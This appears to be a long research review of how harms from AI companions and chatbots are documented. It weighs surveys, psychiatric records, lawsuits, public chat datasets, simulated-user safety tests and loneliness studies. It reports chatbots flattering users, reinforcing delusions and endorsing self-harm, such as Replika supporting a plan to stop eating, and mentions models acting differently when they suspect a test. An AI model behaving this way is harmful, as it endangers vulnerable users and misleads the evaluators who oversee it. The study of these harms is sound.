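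In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Either change might have contributed. But the form opened in August, and people are more likely to report something that happened recently.

The Human Line Project collected these reports and also helped Moore and colleagues find participants, so the two studies may describe some of the same people. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had recruited separately.

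Gareth would probably be in neither study. He thinks the chatbot helped him through a bad winter, so he has no reason to fill in a form about harm. His brother has noticed that Gareth no longer answers the phone, but doesn't know about the chatbot.

### Medical notes and court filings

Psychiatrists' notes sometimes record chatbot use that patients would not report to a researcher. A team that included Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. The chatbot use most often appeared to have strengthened a delusion, but other notes described possible effects on mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

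These records have two advantages over reports from a support group: a clinician had assessed the patient, and had written the note for the patient's care rather than for a study of chatbots. But the rate of 38 in 54,000, or 0.07 percent, could be lower or higher than the risk of harm to chatbot users. It is too low if many of the patients never used a chatbot, if staff did not ask about chatbots, or if patients kept quiet about using them, as most students in therapy did in the Belgian survey. But some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot, which would make the rate too high.

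Court filings have made public details of one user's history with ChatGPT that no outside researcher could have obtained from the provider. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide at 16. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents' lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They said that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that nothing had stopped the conversations.

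In its response that November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Both sides' figures can be true, because a reply that refers someone to a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The count of 1,275 therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT made things worse.

To find out, someone would have to read the replies in order, but OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can read only what each side chose to quote. The filings are still important evidence about OpenAI's systems. If the parents' account is right, the software detected the danger many times, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

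### Harms that nobody thought to ask about

Public complaints have alerted researchers to problems they might not have asked about. A 2021 questionnaire on AI companions might have covered loneliness and dependence, but probably not whether the user's "brother" had made a sexual advance or whether a chatbot had tried to sell blurred photos of itself. Zhang and colleagues could add cheating to their list of harms only because users had posted about it.

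The same is true of grief over software updates. About one in six of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts were about model changes and loss. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, some members wrote about their companions as if they had died. One member applied for a job with 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the old model. A loneliness questionnaire might have detected that person's distress, but not the reason for it.

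A single log can also prove that something is possible. If a provider claims that its chatbot never encourages violence, one authentic transcript of it doing so would refute the claim. Moore and colleagues' transcripts show how a conversation goes wrong step by step, and their group has since used some of them to test other chatbots.

Medicine has long relied on cases like these. In December 1961, *The Lancet* published a short letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had seen severe birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. Thalidomide was the cause, and the letter helped alert other doctors. In 1998 the same journal published a report on 12 children that set off a scare that the MMR vaccine caused autism. Large studies found no link, and the journal later retracted the report.

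One reason for the difference is that the birth defects thalidomide caused were otherwise very rare, so even a few cases among children whose mothers had taken the drug were strong evidence. Autism is much more common, and many parents first notice it at about the age when children get the vaccine. Delusions and suicidal thoughts are also common enough that many chatbot users would have them by coincidence.

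Each year, roughly 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. At that rate, about 240,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would talk to it about their delusions. Some would come to believe that it was conscious, just as earlier patients believed that the television was sending them messages. Thousands of alarming logs could therefore exist even if chatbots had never caused a case of psychosis.

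Chatbots may still be harmful. Unlike a television, a chatbot can answer a patient's questions and help work out the details of a theory, so it might turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief. But a collection of cases can't show how often that happens.

### How common is flattery among everyone else?

Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers serious harm, and 80 percent of harmed users' chats contain flattery. The risk for someone whose chats contain flattery also depends on how common flattery is among other users:

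risk = (h × a) ÷ (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

Here h is the share of all users who are harmed, a is the share of harmed users whose chats contain flattery, and b is the share of unharmed users whose chats do. Studies of people who come forward can estimate a, but not h or b. The table compares two values of b among a million users, of whom 1,000 are harmed.

| | 75% of other users' chats contain flattery | 20% of other users' chats contain flattery |
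|---|---|---|
| Harmed users with flattery | 800 | 800 |
| Other users with flattery | 749,250 | 199,800 |
| Risk for users with flattery | 0.11% | 0.40% |
| Risk for users without flattery | 0.08% | 0.025% |

In the first case, users whose chats contain flattery are 1.3 times as likely to be harmed as other users, and in the second they are 16 times as likely. The logs of the harmed users are identical in both cases. Even in the second case, more than 99 percent of users whose chats contain flattery come to no serious harm.

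The same problem affects the finding that 15 of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants (79 percent) expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. About 68 percent of the people who donated their Character.AI chats had probably taken part in romantic role-play, though the comparison is rough because the services and definitions differ. With only 19 participants, the 79 percent figure is compatible with a true rate of about 54 to 94 percent, so romance might be no more common among harmed users than among Character.AI users in general.

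Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of guidance conversations, but that figure can't be compared with the 70 percent in Moore and colleagues' study either. Anthropic rated whole conversations, while Moore and colleagues rated single messages and counted some restatements of what the user had said as sycophantic.

#### Finding a comparison group

A useful comparison group would be people who used the same chatbot in the same months and did not come to harm. They should be similar to the harmed users in age and mental health history, because a person's history may affect both what they discuss and how they fare. Researchers would apply the same codes to both sets of chats, and the people checking the labels should not know which users had been harmed. This design, called a case-control study, could show how many times more likely harm is among users whose chats contain flattery, but not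 how common harm is overall.

It would be sensible to run the analysis both with and without matching people on how much they use the chatbot. Heavy users exchange more messages and so have more chances of being flattered, which is a reason to match them. But if flattery does harm by keeping people talking, comparing only people with the same hours of use would hide part of the effect.

Even if the groups differed greatly, researchers would need dated logs to check whether the flattery came before the harm. A randomised experiment would be more convincing. No ethics board should let researchers try to make people delusional, but they could randomly assign some users to a less flattering version of a chatbot and see whether those users do better.

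Researchers need more people to detect a smaller difference between groups. If 80 percent of harmed users' chats and 20 percent of other users' chats contain flattery, about a dozen people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the figures are 80 and 75 percent, researchers would need about 1,100 in each. With a good comparison group, the 19 histories that Moore and colleagues already have could be enough to detect a very large difference, but not a small one.

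## Can public chat collections or simulated users stand in for real conversations?

Public chat collections and simulated users both give researchers conversations without a provider's help, but these differ from the conversations people have with an AI companion. Anyone can download more than a million real chatbot conversations, which might serve as the comparison group that studies of harmed users lack. Other researchers have language models play the users.

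### What the public collections contain

The best-known collection is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put a free chat page on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, and connected it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to have their chats collected and published before typing anything. The page gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

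About 59 percent of these conversations consisted of one message and one reply, and only 3.7 percent went beyond ten exchanges. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9 percent began with a request for help with writing, and most of the others began with requests for analysis, code, facts or mathematics. The researchers do not list companionship as a category.

A later release runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, could link conversations only through scrambled internet addresses. The cleaned data had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 per address, so a relationship lasting months would be very hard to find. One cleaning step removed 3,099 addresses that averaged 218 conversations each. Many presumably belonged to automated programs, but someone who started a new chat every night would reach 218 in just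 over seven months.

The newer *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses better models and has longer conversations, with a median of eight messages compared with two in WildChat. The researchers paid 1,058 people from Prolific to chat with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. But the researchers gave participants only ten minutes per task and asked them to think of a daily task that AI could help with. Relationships, which could include advice about a spouse or a friend, came up in 6.2 percent of conversations, and fiction in 0.1 percent. By contrast, most of the people who donated Character.AI chats to Zhang and colleagues had probably taken part in romantic role-play.

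### Why a free chat page attracts different talk

A companion app offers a character with a name and personality that remembers the user between visits, whereas WildChat's page offered an empty text box and no account to store memories. Its main attraction was probably free access to GPT-4, which otherwise required a subscription. About a quarter of the users were in Russia or China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues think most users had links to the IT community, because of where they hosted the page.

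Anonymity probably attracted some people who wanted sexual content. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6 percent of users' messages, mostly for sexual content. One widely shared prompt for producing erotica appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users. But someone who wants an explicit story may have little in common with someone in love with a character. People may also have been reluctant to confide after reading on the consent screen that their words could be published.

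WildChat is therefore a poor comparison group for people who developed delusions over thousands of messages. Romance and flattery might be rarer in WildChat simply because most of its users asked one question and left. It is more useful for studying how people phrase requests and react to replies, and researchers have used it to check whether simulated users behave like real ones.

### How a simulated-user test works

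In a typical test, one language model simulates a person in difficulty, the chatbot replies, and another model judges the replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) applied this method to Replika and then to Character.AI.

They first had language models write personas, which are detailed descriptions of imaginary users. A clinical psychologist helped choose nine: a man and a woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders), and one "incel", a man who resents women over his lack of a partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash played all nine, partly because it could stay in character without interrupting with safety warnings. Each persona first had about 40 friendly exchanges with its companion about subjects such as childhood, work and hobbies, so that the account would not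 be completely new.

The personas then acted out 25 risky scenarios, each capped at 15 turns. All personas shared five scenarios, such as sharing financial details, and each type of persona had four of its own, such as pledging to restrict food. Another model checked each persona's message before it was sent and requested a rewrite if it didn't fit the persona and scenario. GPT-5 then labelled each of the companion's replies as harmful or not. On 250 Replika exchanges that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86.8 percent of the time.

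By this measure, 15.2 percent of Replika's 1,674 replies and 35.7 percent of Character.AI's 1,586 were harmful. Many of the harmful replies were warm. When one persona felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support the plan. It also told a depressed persona, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

### What such a rate means

The researchers chose scenarios in which harm was likely, so the 35.7 percent figure does not mean that a third of the replies people receive on Character.AI are harmful. The rate depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In the Replika test, the personas stated an intention to do something risky in 11.0 percent of their messages, and 65.8 percent of the replies to those messages were harmful. These replies contributed 7.2 percentage points to Replika's overall rate, or about half of it. If real users stated such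 intentions in one message out of 1,000 and Replika gave harmful replies to them equally often, those replies would contribute only 0.07 points.

The overall rate also includes the friendly opening exchanges, which were nearly all harmless. The published breakdown implies that leaving them out would raise Replika's rate to about 18 percent, although the app's behaviour is the same.

The rates for single scenarios come from very few conversations. When personas with eating disorders wanted to compensate for eating, 62.5 percent of Replika's replies were harmful. The published percentages suggest about 16 replies per conversation, so this was probably 20 of 32 replies, from one conversation with each of the two personas. In the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, no replies were harmful, but that result also seems to come from two conversations.

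In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They created 100 settings for each of the 13 kinds of harmful behaviour that researchers had found in Replika users' Reddit posts. Each of the 1,300 settings combined a persona, a matching companion character and a short scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for a particular harmful behaviour. Ten models played the companion without being told the test's purpose, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the companion had shown the behaviour.

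On average, 9.8 percent of conversations with one exchange were unsafe, rising to 28.1 percent of those with seven. The seven-exchange rates ranged from 5.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9 percent for Qwen3-32B. A model has seven chances to give an unsafe reply in a seven-exchange conversation, so the higher rate does not show that models became less safe as conversations continued. If each reply had an independent 9.8 percent chance of being unsafe, 51 percent of seven-exchange conversations would contain at least one.

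The researchers chose Gemini to play the user after it produced the highest failure rate in a comparison. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but the results can't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. They also tested general models with character descriptions, not finished companion apps with their own filters and memory.

### Testing the model people actually use

Automated tests usually reach models through a programming interface, but most people use an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led audit, compared the two routes. The researchers used each of 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, and for the website half, research assistants pasted its messages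 into ChatGPT by hand.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the programming interface as on the website. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the interface. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so researchers can't apply one correction to all results from programming interfaces.

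The results also changed over time. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark using the same openings found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good from GPT-5's API. When the Princeton team tested the model under the same name in October, good behaviour was about ten times as common as bad. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and agreement between the human graders was moderate. But a reversal that large means a safety score can be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name has not changed.

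### Replaying real people's messages

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real messages instead of invented ones. Its 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, come from the chats of 18 people who had told the researchers' Stanford group that they had been psychologically harmed. A model reads an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The test then replaces that reply with the original chatbot's and repeats the process at the user's next message. Because the user never responds to the new replies, the test can't show whether a better one would have calmed the person down.

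Delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, appeared in 86.2 percent of the original replies and 15.6 percent of GPT-5.4's. This gap exaggerates the improvement, because GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, had a rate of 50.3 percent when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts.

One reason is that the researchers had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. Suppose a model gives a delusional reply half the time, and researchers keep only those cases. If they rerun the model on them, the rate will fall from 100 to about 50 percent. Missing memory, hidden instructions or a different version of GPT-4o may also have contributed, and Moore and colleagues warn that their test may underestimate the behaviour in real use. The 50.3 percent from the rerun is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4 than the original 86.2 percent.

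The test also shows that conversation history affects the results. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Those 350 messages are less than 2 percent of the roughly 20,600 that the average person in the group's earlier study had exchanged.

| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Conversation before the last reply |
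|---|---|---|
| Juneja and Lomidze | A model | About 40 friendly exchanges, then a scenario of about 15 turns |
| Liao and colleagues | A model | Up to 6 exchanges |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A model | 19 exchanges, with no memory of other chats |
| Moore and colleagues | Real users | Usually about 20 messages, or several hundred in a separate analysis |

Gareth had been talking to his chatbot most nights for weeks before he asked about his brother. A simulation could start with that question, but the chatbot's reply might depend on what he had already said about his marriage.

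### Can a model imitate someone in distress?

*The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in symptom questionnaires as if they were psychiatric patients, and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. Real people with the same severity have different symptoms, so one may sleep badly while another sleeps well but feels worthless. On a depression questionnaire, people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10 to 15 percent of the questions, but no model did so for more than 4.5 percent. In another comparison, students told to fake an injury for money were much closer to genuinely injured students in their use of "not at all" than any model was.

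These findings weaken one of Juneja and Lomidze's checks, in which each persona completed a questionnaire for its condition. All scored in the severe or clinical range, but a model that reports nearly every symptom will pass that check easily.

Simulated patients also seem to recover too quickly. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) found that the simulated patients moved on from describing their problems by about their third message, while more than 40 percent of the human patients' messages still described problems throughout the first 16 turns. However, some of the human patients were acting, because the researchers couldn't get real clinical conversations.

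Most simulated users are also easier to talk to than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in about 1,000 public chats, many from WildChat. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote at least 659 when simulating them. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback.

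Simulated users can miss a real person's complaint, as an example from ThoughtTrace shows. After several sympathetic questions from the chatbot, an anxious participant asked why it never offered solutions. Three leading models tried to predict that message from the conversation alone, and all three instead wrote a compliant answer to the chatbot's latest question.

Simulated users need to react realistically to disagreement, especially in research on delusions. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that WildChat users who replied pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges to their views and 8.2 percent of endorsements. A GPT model playing the same users pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. It sometimes disputed a claim its own character had just made, because the claim was wrong. A simulated user that corrects its own delusion is of little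 use for studying how delusions grow. Two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like real users, but they pushed back far too often overall.

These errors bias the results in different directions. A cooperative simulated user may make a chatbot look safer than it is, while one instructed to provoke harm will make it look more dangerous.

### When a model recognises a test

A chatbot may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that this can happen even when the model doesn't mention the test, and that the effect varies between models. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. The suspicion may have made the model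 more careful, or the tasks that looked like tests may have been more obviously dangerous.

It isn't clear how far this applies to companions, but tests of them can contain clues too. To protect people's identities, DelusionEval replaced their names with fictional full names, some with professional titles. These could look odd in an intimate conversation.

### What simulation does well

The strongest argument for simulation, made in *MHSafeEval* (2026), is that it puts no vulnerable user at risk. The chatbot's replies are real even though the user is invented. Replika promised to support a simulated user's plan to go without food, and its maker can't dismiss that promise just because a program wrote the user's messages.

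Researchers can also repeat a simulation and change one thing at a time. They could send Gareth's question about his brother 700 times to a chatbot with memory and 700 times to the same chatbot without it. That would usually be enough to detect a difference if 15 percent of one version's replies were harmful and 10 percent of the other's. Researchers could not isolate the effect of memory as cleanly from logs, because people who turn it off may differ from those who leave it on.

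If the simulated Gareth is too talkative with both versions, much of the error will cancel out. But if he reacts the same way to an agreeable chatbot and one that challenges him, as Huang's GPT-based users tended to, the simulation could miss the effect the researchers are looking for.

Better information about real people can make simulated users more realistic. *The Average Patient* gave a model real symptom profiles to put into words, which restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. Judging whether a whole conversation is realistic is harder. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a mental health test for chatbots, points out that clinicians may compare simulated chats with therapy sessions, although people talk more directly to chatbots than in therapy.

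Donated companion chats would be a better standard for testing simulated users. Researchers could give a model the first part of a real conversation and compare the user message it writes next with what the person wrote, as Huang did with WildChat. They would need chats from people in distress as well as from typical users, but so far only a few hundred people have donated their companion chats to the studies described here.

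## How do limits on access shape which harms get documented?

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot will support a plan to stop eating, but not that a real user has drifted away from his brother. Every other source of evidence also detects some harms better than others. The table gives a rough judgement of which harms each source can detect. "People who come forward" covers public posts, reports to support groups and court filings.

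| Harm | Surveys and interviews | Company log analyses | Donated chats | People who come forward | Simulated users | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive or sexual messages | Partly, if users remember | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, if logged |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Partly, from survivors | Yes | Rarely, too few cases | Yes, including deaths | Yes | No, unethical |
| Delusions | Rarely, until users recover | Partly, from the text | Rarely, too few cases | Yes | Only the chatbot's part | No, unethical |
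| Dependence | Partly, if users recognise it | Partly, if accounts are followed | Partly, from long histories | Partly, once severe | No | Partly, over weeks |
| Loss of human contact | Yes, if repeated | Only if mentioned | Yes, if joined to surveys | Partly, from relatives | No | Yes, over weeks |
| Manipulation to keep users engaged | Rarely, if unnoticed | Yes | Yes | Partly, if noticed | Yes | Yes, if designs differ |
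| Privacy loss | Partly, users' worries | Partly, what users disclose | Partly, what users disclose | Partly, from court filings | Partly, the chatbot's questions | No |

Researchers know most about harms that a single quoted message can show. A screenshot of an unwanted sexual advance needs little explanation, and a second researcher can check it in seconds. Dependence is harder to show this way. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found it in a set of 582 posts that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. Some users felt they had to look after the chatbot's emotional needs. The posts were enough to describe the problem, but not to show how it developed or how many users had it.

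No single reply about Gareth's brother would be newsworthy. If the chatbot harmed Gareth, it did so through two weeks of increasingly certain replies, which he doesn't consider harmful. People can also fail to notice manipulation. Someone who stays because a companion says it will miss him may believe he simply wanted to keep talking. Most privacy loss happens after the conversation ends, so even a complete log would not show it. The public learned through a bankruptcy case who wanted to buy Character.AI's archive.

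Researchers have difficulty finding people who have stopped using AI companions. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey of Character.AI users, 108 had stopped using the service. Another 743 people from the first survey did not answer the second, and some of them may have left Character.AI because it upset them. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using the service, so a survey of current users will include too many enthusiasts. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* deliberately included former users, but it had only 16 participants. Evidence about people who died can come only from relatives, doctors, courts, or logs that someone else holds.

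### Which users and products are missing?

Much of the research on abusive messages concerns Replika, whose users post a lot in public. The large collections of screenshots and app reviews came from these users, as did the 582 posts about dependence. Yet Juneja and Lomidze cite about 542,000 monthly users for Replika, less than a twentieth of Character.AI's 12 million.

Reports of delusions and other serious harm mostly concern products other than Replika. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 15 named Character.AI and only one named Replika, although the form for relatives listed Replika as an answer. Replika may seldom feed delusions, or its users may seldom write to that support group, but the reports don't show which.

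A study limited to companion apps would also miss many people who use AI for company. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used AI socially. Three quarters named a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion, and only a fifth named a dedicated app. Smaller apps appear mainly in interview studies. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) includes users of Nomi and Kindroid, and *If I Can See You* (2026) includes users of Paradot and SpicyChat. But *If I Can See You* had 17 participants spread over about ten products, too few for researchers to learn much about any one product.

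Reviews of the research give some idea of which countries and ages it covers.

| Subject of the review | Works | Where they come from | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship with machines, including robots | 71 | United States 19, China 9, Britain 5, Norway 5 | Adults only, in the empirical studies |
| Problematic AI use | 37 | China 17, Peru 4, Philippines 3 | 20 studied college or university students |
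| AI and social connection in later life, including robots | 47 | United States 16, South Korea 6, Japan 5, Taiwan 5, mainland China 2 | Older adults |

The first row comes from Banks and Li, who counted works by the country of the first author's institution. The second comes from Dagnino and colleagues, and the third from *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults*. A single team can change such small counts. For example, four of Norway's five works come from a few researchers who often publish together.

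#### Chinese users and people who don't write in English

Surveys include many Chinese users, since almost half the studies of problematic use took place in China. But Banks and Li searched only for works in English, and the larger donation studies collected chats from ChatGPT, Replika or Character.AI. Zhang and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the United States for their first Character.AI study. Researchers outside China therefore know about Chinese users mostly through questionnaire scores. China's privacy law gives people a right to copy their personal data, so donation studies there should be possible.

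Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, interviewed ten Chinese people who had used companion apps for at least six months. They used the interviews to improve a questionnaire, which 612 people in mainland China then answered. As the researchers had predicted, people who felt more attached to their companions tended to be less lonely and happier with their lives. The survey measured loneliness, well-being and social life, but not what the chatbots wrote, so it could not have uncovered unwanted sexual advances like Replika's.

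#### Older adults

Studies of older people often test robots or voice assistants that a researcher or care home provides. *Exploring Non-Embodied AI-Based Digital Companions for Older Adults in Aging and Care*, a review of companions without a robot body, was still at the planning stage in mid-2026. Reddit also provides little evidence about older people. Only two of the 17 people in *If I Can See You* were 65 or over.

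Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, recruited participants offline. Staff at six health centres in Guangzhou introduced the study to residents aged 60 or over, and research assistants gave them paper questionnaires, reading the questions aloud to anyone who needed help. Of the 427 people in the analysis, 168 had used AI in the previous three months for company, to share feelings or to seek reassurance. The questionnaire listed Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi, three Chinese assistants that rarely appear in English-language research on companionship.

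Recruiting through health centres reaches people who would never answer an advertisement on Reddit, but it would miss people who avoid the centres or are too ill to attend. The researchers also chose centres that were willing to help, so their figure of 39 percent using AI for companionship is not an estimate for Guangzhou as a whole.

#### Minors and people who don't post

Several surveys include teenagers, and the largest sample in Dagnino and colleagues' review consisted of 3,843 adolescents, but researchers have far fewer of teenagers' chatbot conversations. Research on "young people" may also leave out most minors. Skoog, Obaid and colleagues reviewed 58 papers on chatbots and young people's mental health, but defined young people as those aged 16 to 25. In the related field of digital tools for adolescent mental health, *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent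 mental health (2020–2025)* found that only 4 of 19 studies were limited to participants aged 17 or under, while another nine mixed minors with adults.

Many interview studies recruit on Reddit because companion users gather there. *Intimate Strangers by Design* acknowledges that recruiting this way favours English speakers who are already invested in their companions and comfortable discussing them in public. Someone who talks to a chatbot in secret, or tries one for a week and gets bored, would probably not be in the sample.

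### Does limited access make harm look smaller?

Known cases probably undercount the actual number, because few people know where to report harm, some don't recognise it, and some have died. The New York Times has documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots, Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports, and the Danish psychiatric records contained 38 possible cases. Together these make about 270, though some people may be counted more than once.

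At ordinary rates of illness, about 240,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would develop a psychotic disorder each year. If the chatbot raised that number by 1 percent, it would cause about 2,400 extra cases a year, roughly nine times as many as these three collections contain. A rise that small would be very hard to detect with any source now available. But most of the people in the known cases may also have become ill without a chatbot. The number of known cases may therefore be far too low, and the share of them blamed on chatbots too high.

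Limited access can also make harm look more common than it is. Replika users chose which excerpts to post, the Character.AI simulation used scenarios written to provoke harm, and people who donated their Character.AI chats had lower well-being than those who did not. Anyone who treated these results as typical of all users would probably overestimate the harm.

Benefits are also easy to miss. Support groups collect reports of harm, but people have less reason to report an evening when a chatbot helped. A suicide may lead to a lawsuit, but if someone decides against suicide, there is no record unless a researcher asks. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts don't prove that Replika saved them, just as a relative's report doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death.

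Uneventful use is documented even less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming. That result counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, although people assigned a companion may form a weaker habit than people who choose one.

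Publicity also influences what researchers study. Juneja and Lomidze begin their paper with a newspaper headline about a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents to learn how unhealthy attachments develop, partly because chats are private. Court documents can be very detailed, but they describe cases that ended badly enough for someone to sue. If the team looks for warning signs only in these cases, it may pick out behaviour that is just as common in harmless attachments. The team is also simulating conversations, which could provide some comparisons.

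### Why studies of loneliness disagree

Researchers have studied loneliness with surveys, posts, chats and experiments, and their results conflict. *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies of chatbots and human connection, including loneliness and social support. The four experiments showed a very large benefit of 1.29 standard deviations, while the four surveys showed no significant link.

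The experiments behind this apparent disagreement between data sources had only 174 participants altogether, and their combined result depended heavily on individual studies. Larger experiments have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students at the University of British Columbia to text a fellow student, talk to a friendly chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The 21-day trial with word games also found no overall effect on loneliness.

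Experiments conflict in large part because they measure loneliness at different times. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, and that only talking to another person worked as well. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) may explain why such relief doesn't last. It compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit faded with repeated use. After a month, users of the two kinds of chatbot did not differ in emotional or social health.

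*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI for 14 days with people who gave it up for one day. The 14-day group felt less lonely and spent more time with people. But the trial removed AI of every kind, so the result may have little to do with companionship. The 14-day group may have asked friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers.

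Survey results also conflict. In Guangzhou, people who used AI for companionship scored about 1.2 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) lower on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 than people who did not, after adjustment for health, income and other circumstances. The difference was largest among people with few friends and relatives to turn to. On Character.AI, people who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users.

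Different kinds of people may choose to use AI in Guangzhou and on Character.AI. The Guangzhou users had more schooling than the non-users, and older people who learn to use a new app may already have been less isolated in ways the survey didn't measure. On Character.AI, people with few confidants were more likely to seek companionship. The Guangzhou survey also compared users with non-users, while the Character.AI survey compared different kinds of users. When Chen and colleagues looked only at users, loneliness was about 0.75 points higher for each additional point on a five-point dependence scale. A two-point difference in dependence therefore went with a larger difference in loneliness than the average gap between users and non-users.

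Even the choice of questionnaire can change the answer. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, greater chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later. Among the same people using the same chatbots, a broader measure of social connection showed no such link, but those who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

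Studies of posts have a different measurement problem, because what people write may not reflect how they feel. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared nearly 2,000 Reddit users' posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned Replika. Their posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar users, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT. The comparison group makes this better evidence than most studies of posts. But software that looks for lonely language could find more of it because a companion, or a community of its users, has made people more open about loneliness.

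The results look like this when sorted by source:

| Source | Less lonely | No clear difference | Lonelier or worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Chen and colleagues; Liu, Lo and colleagues | Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes; Folk and Dunn, broad measure | Zhang and colleagues; Folk and Dunn, single question |
| Posts, reviews and donated chats | De Freitas and colleagues, app reviews | None described here | *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*; Zhang and colleagues, donated chats |
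| Experiments | De Freitas and colleagues, short term | UBC; *Neural steering vectors*; Fang and colleagues, between versions of ChatGPT | *AI Deactivation*, all AI use |

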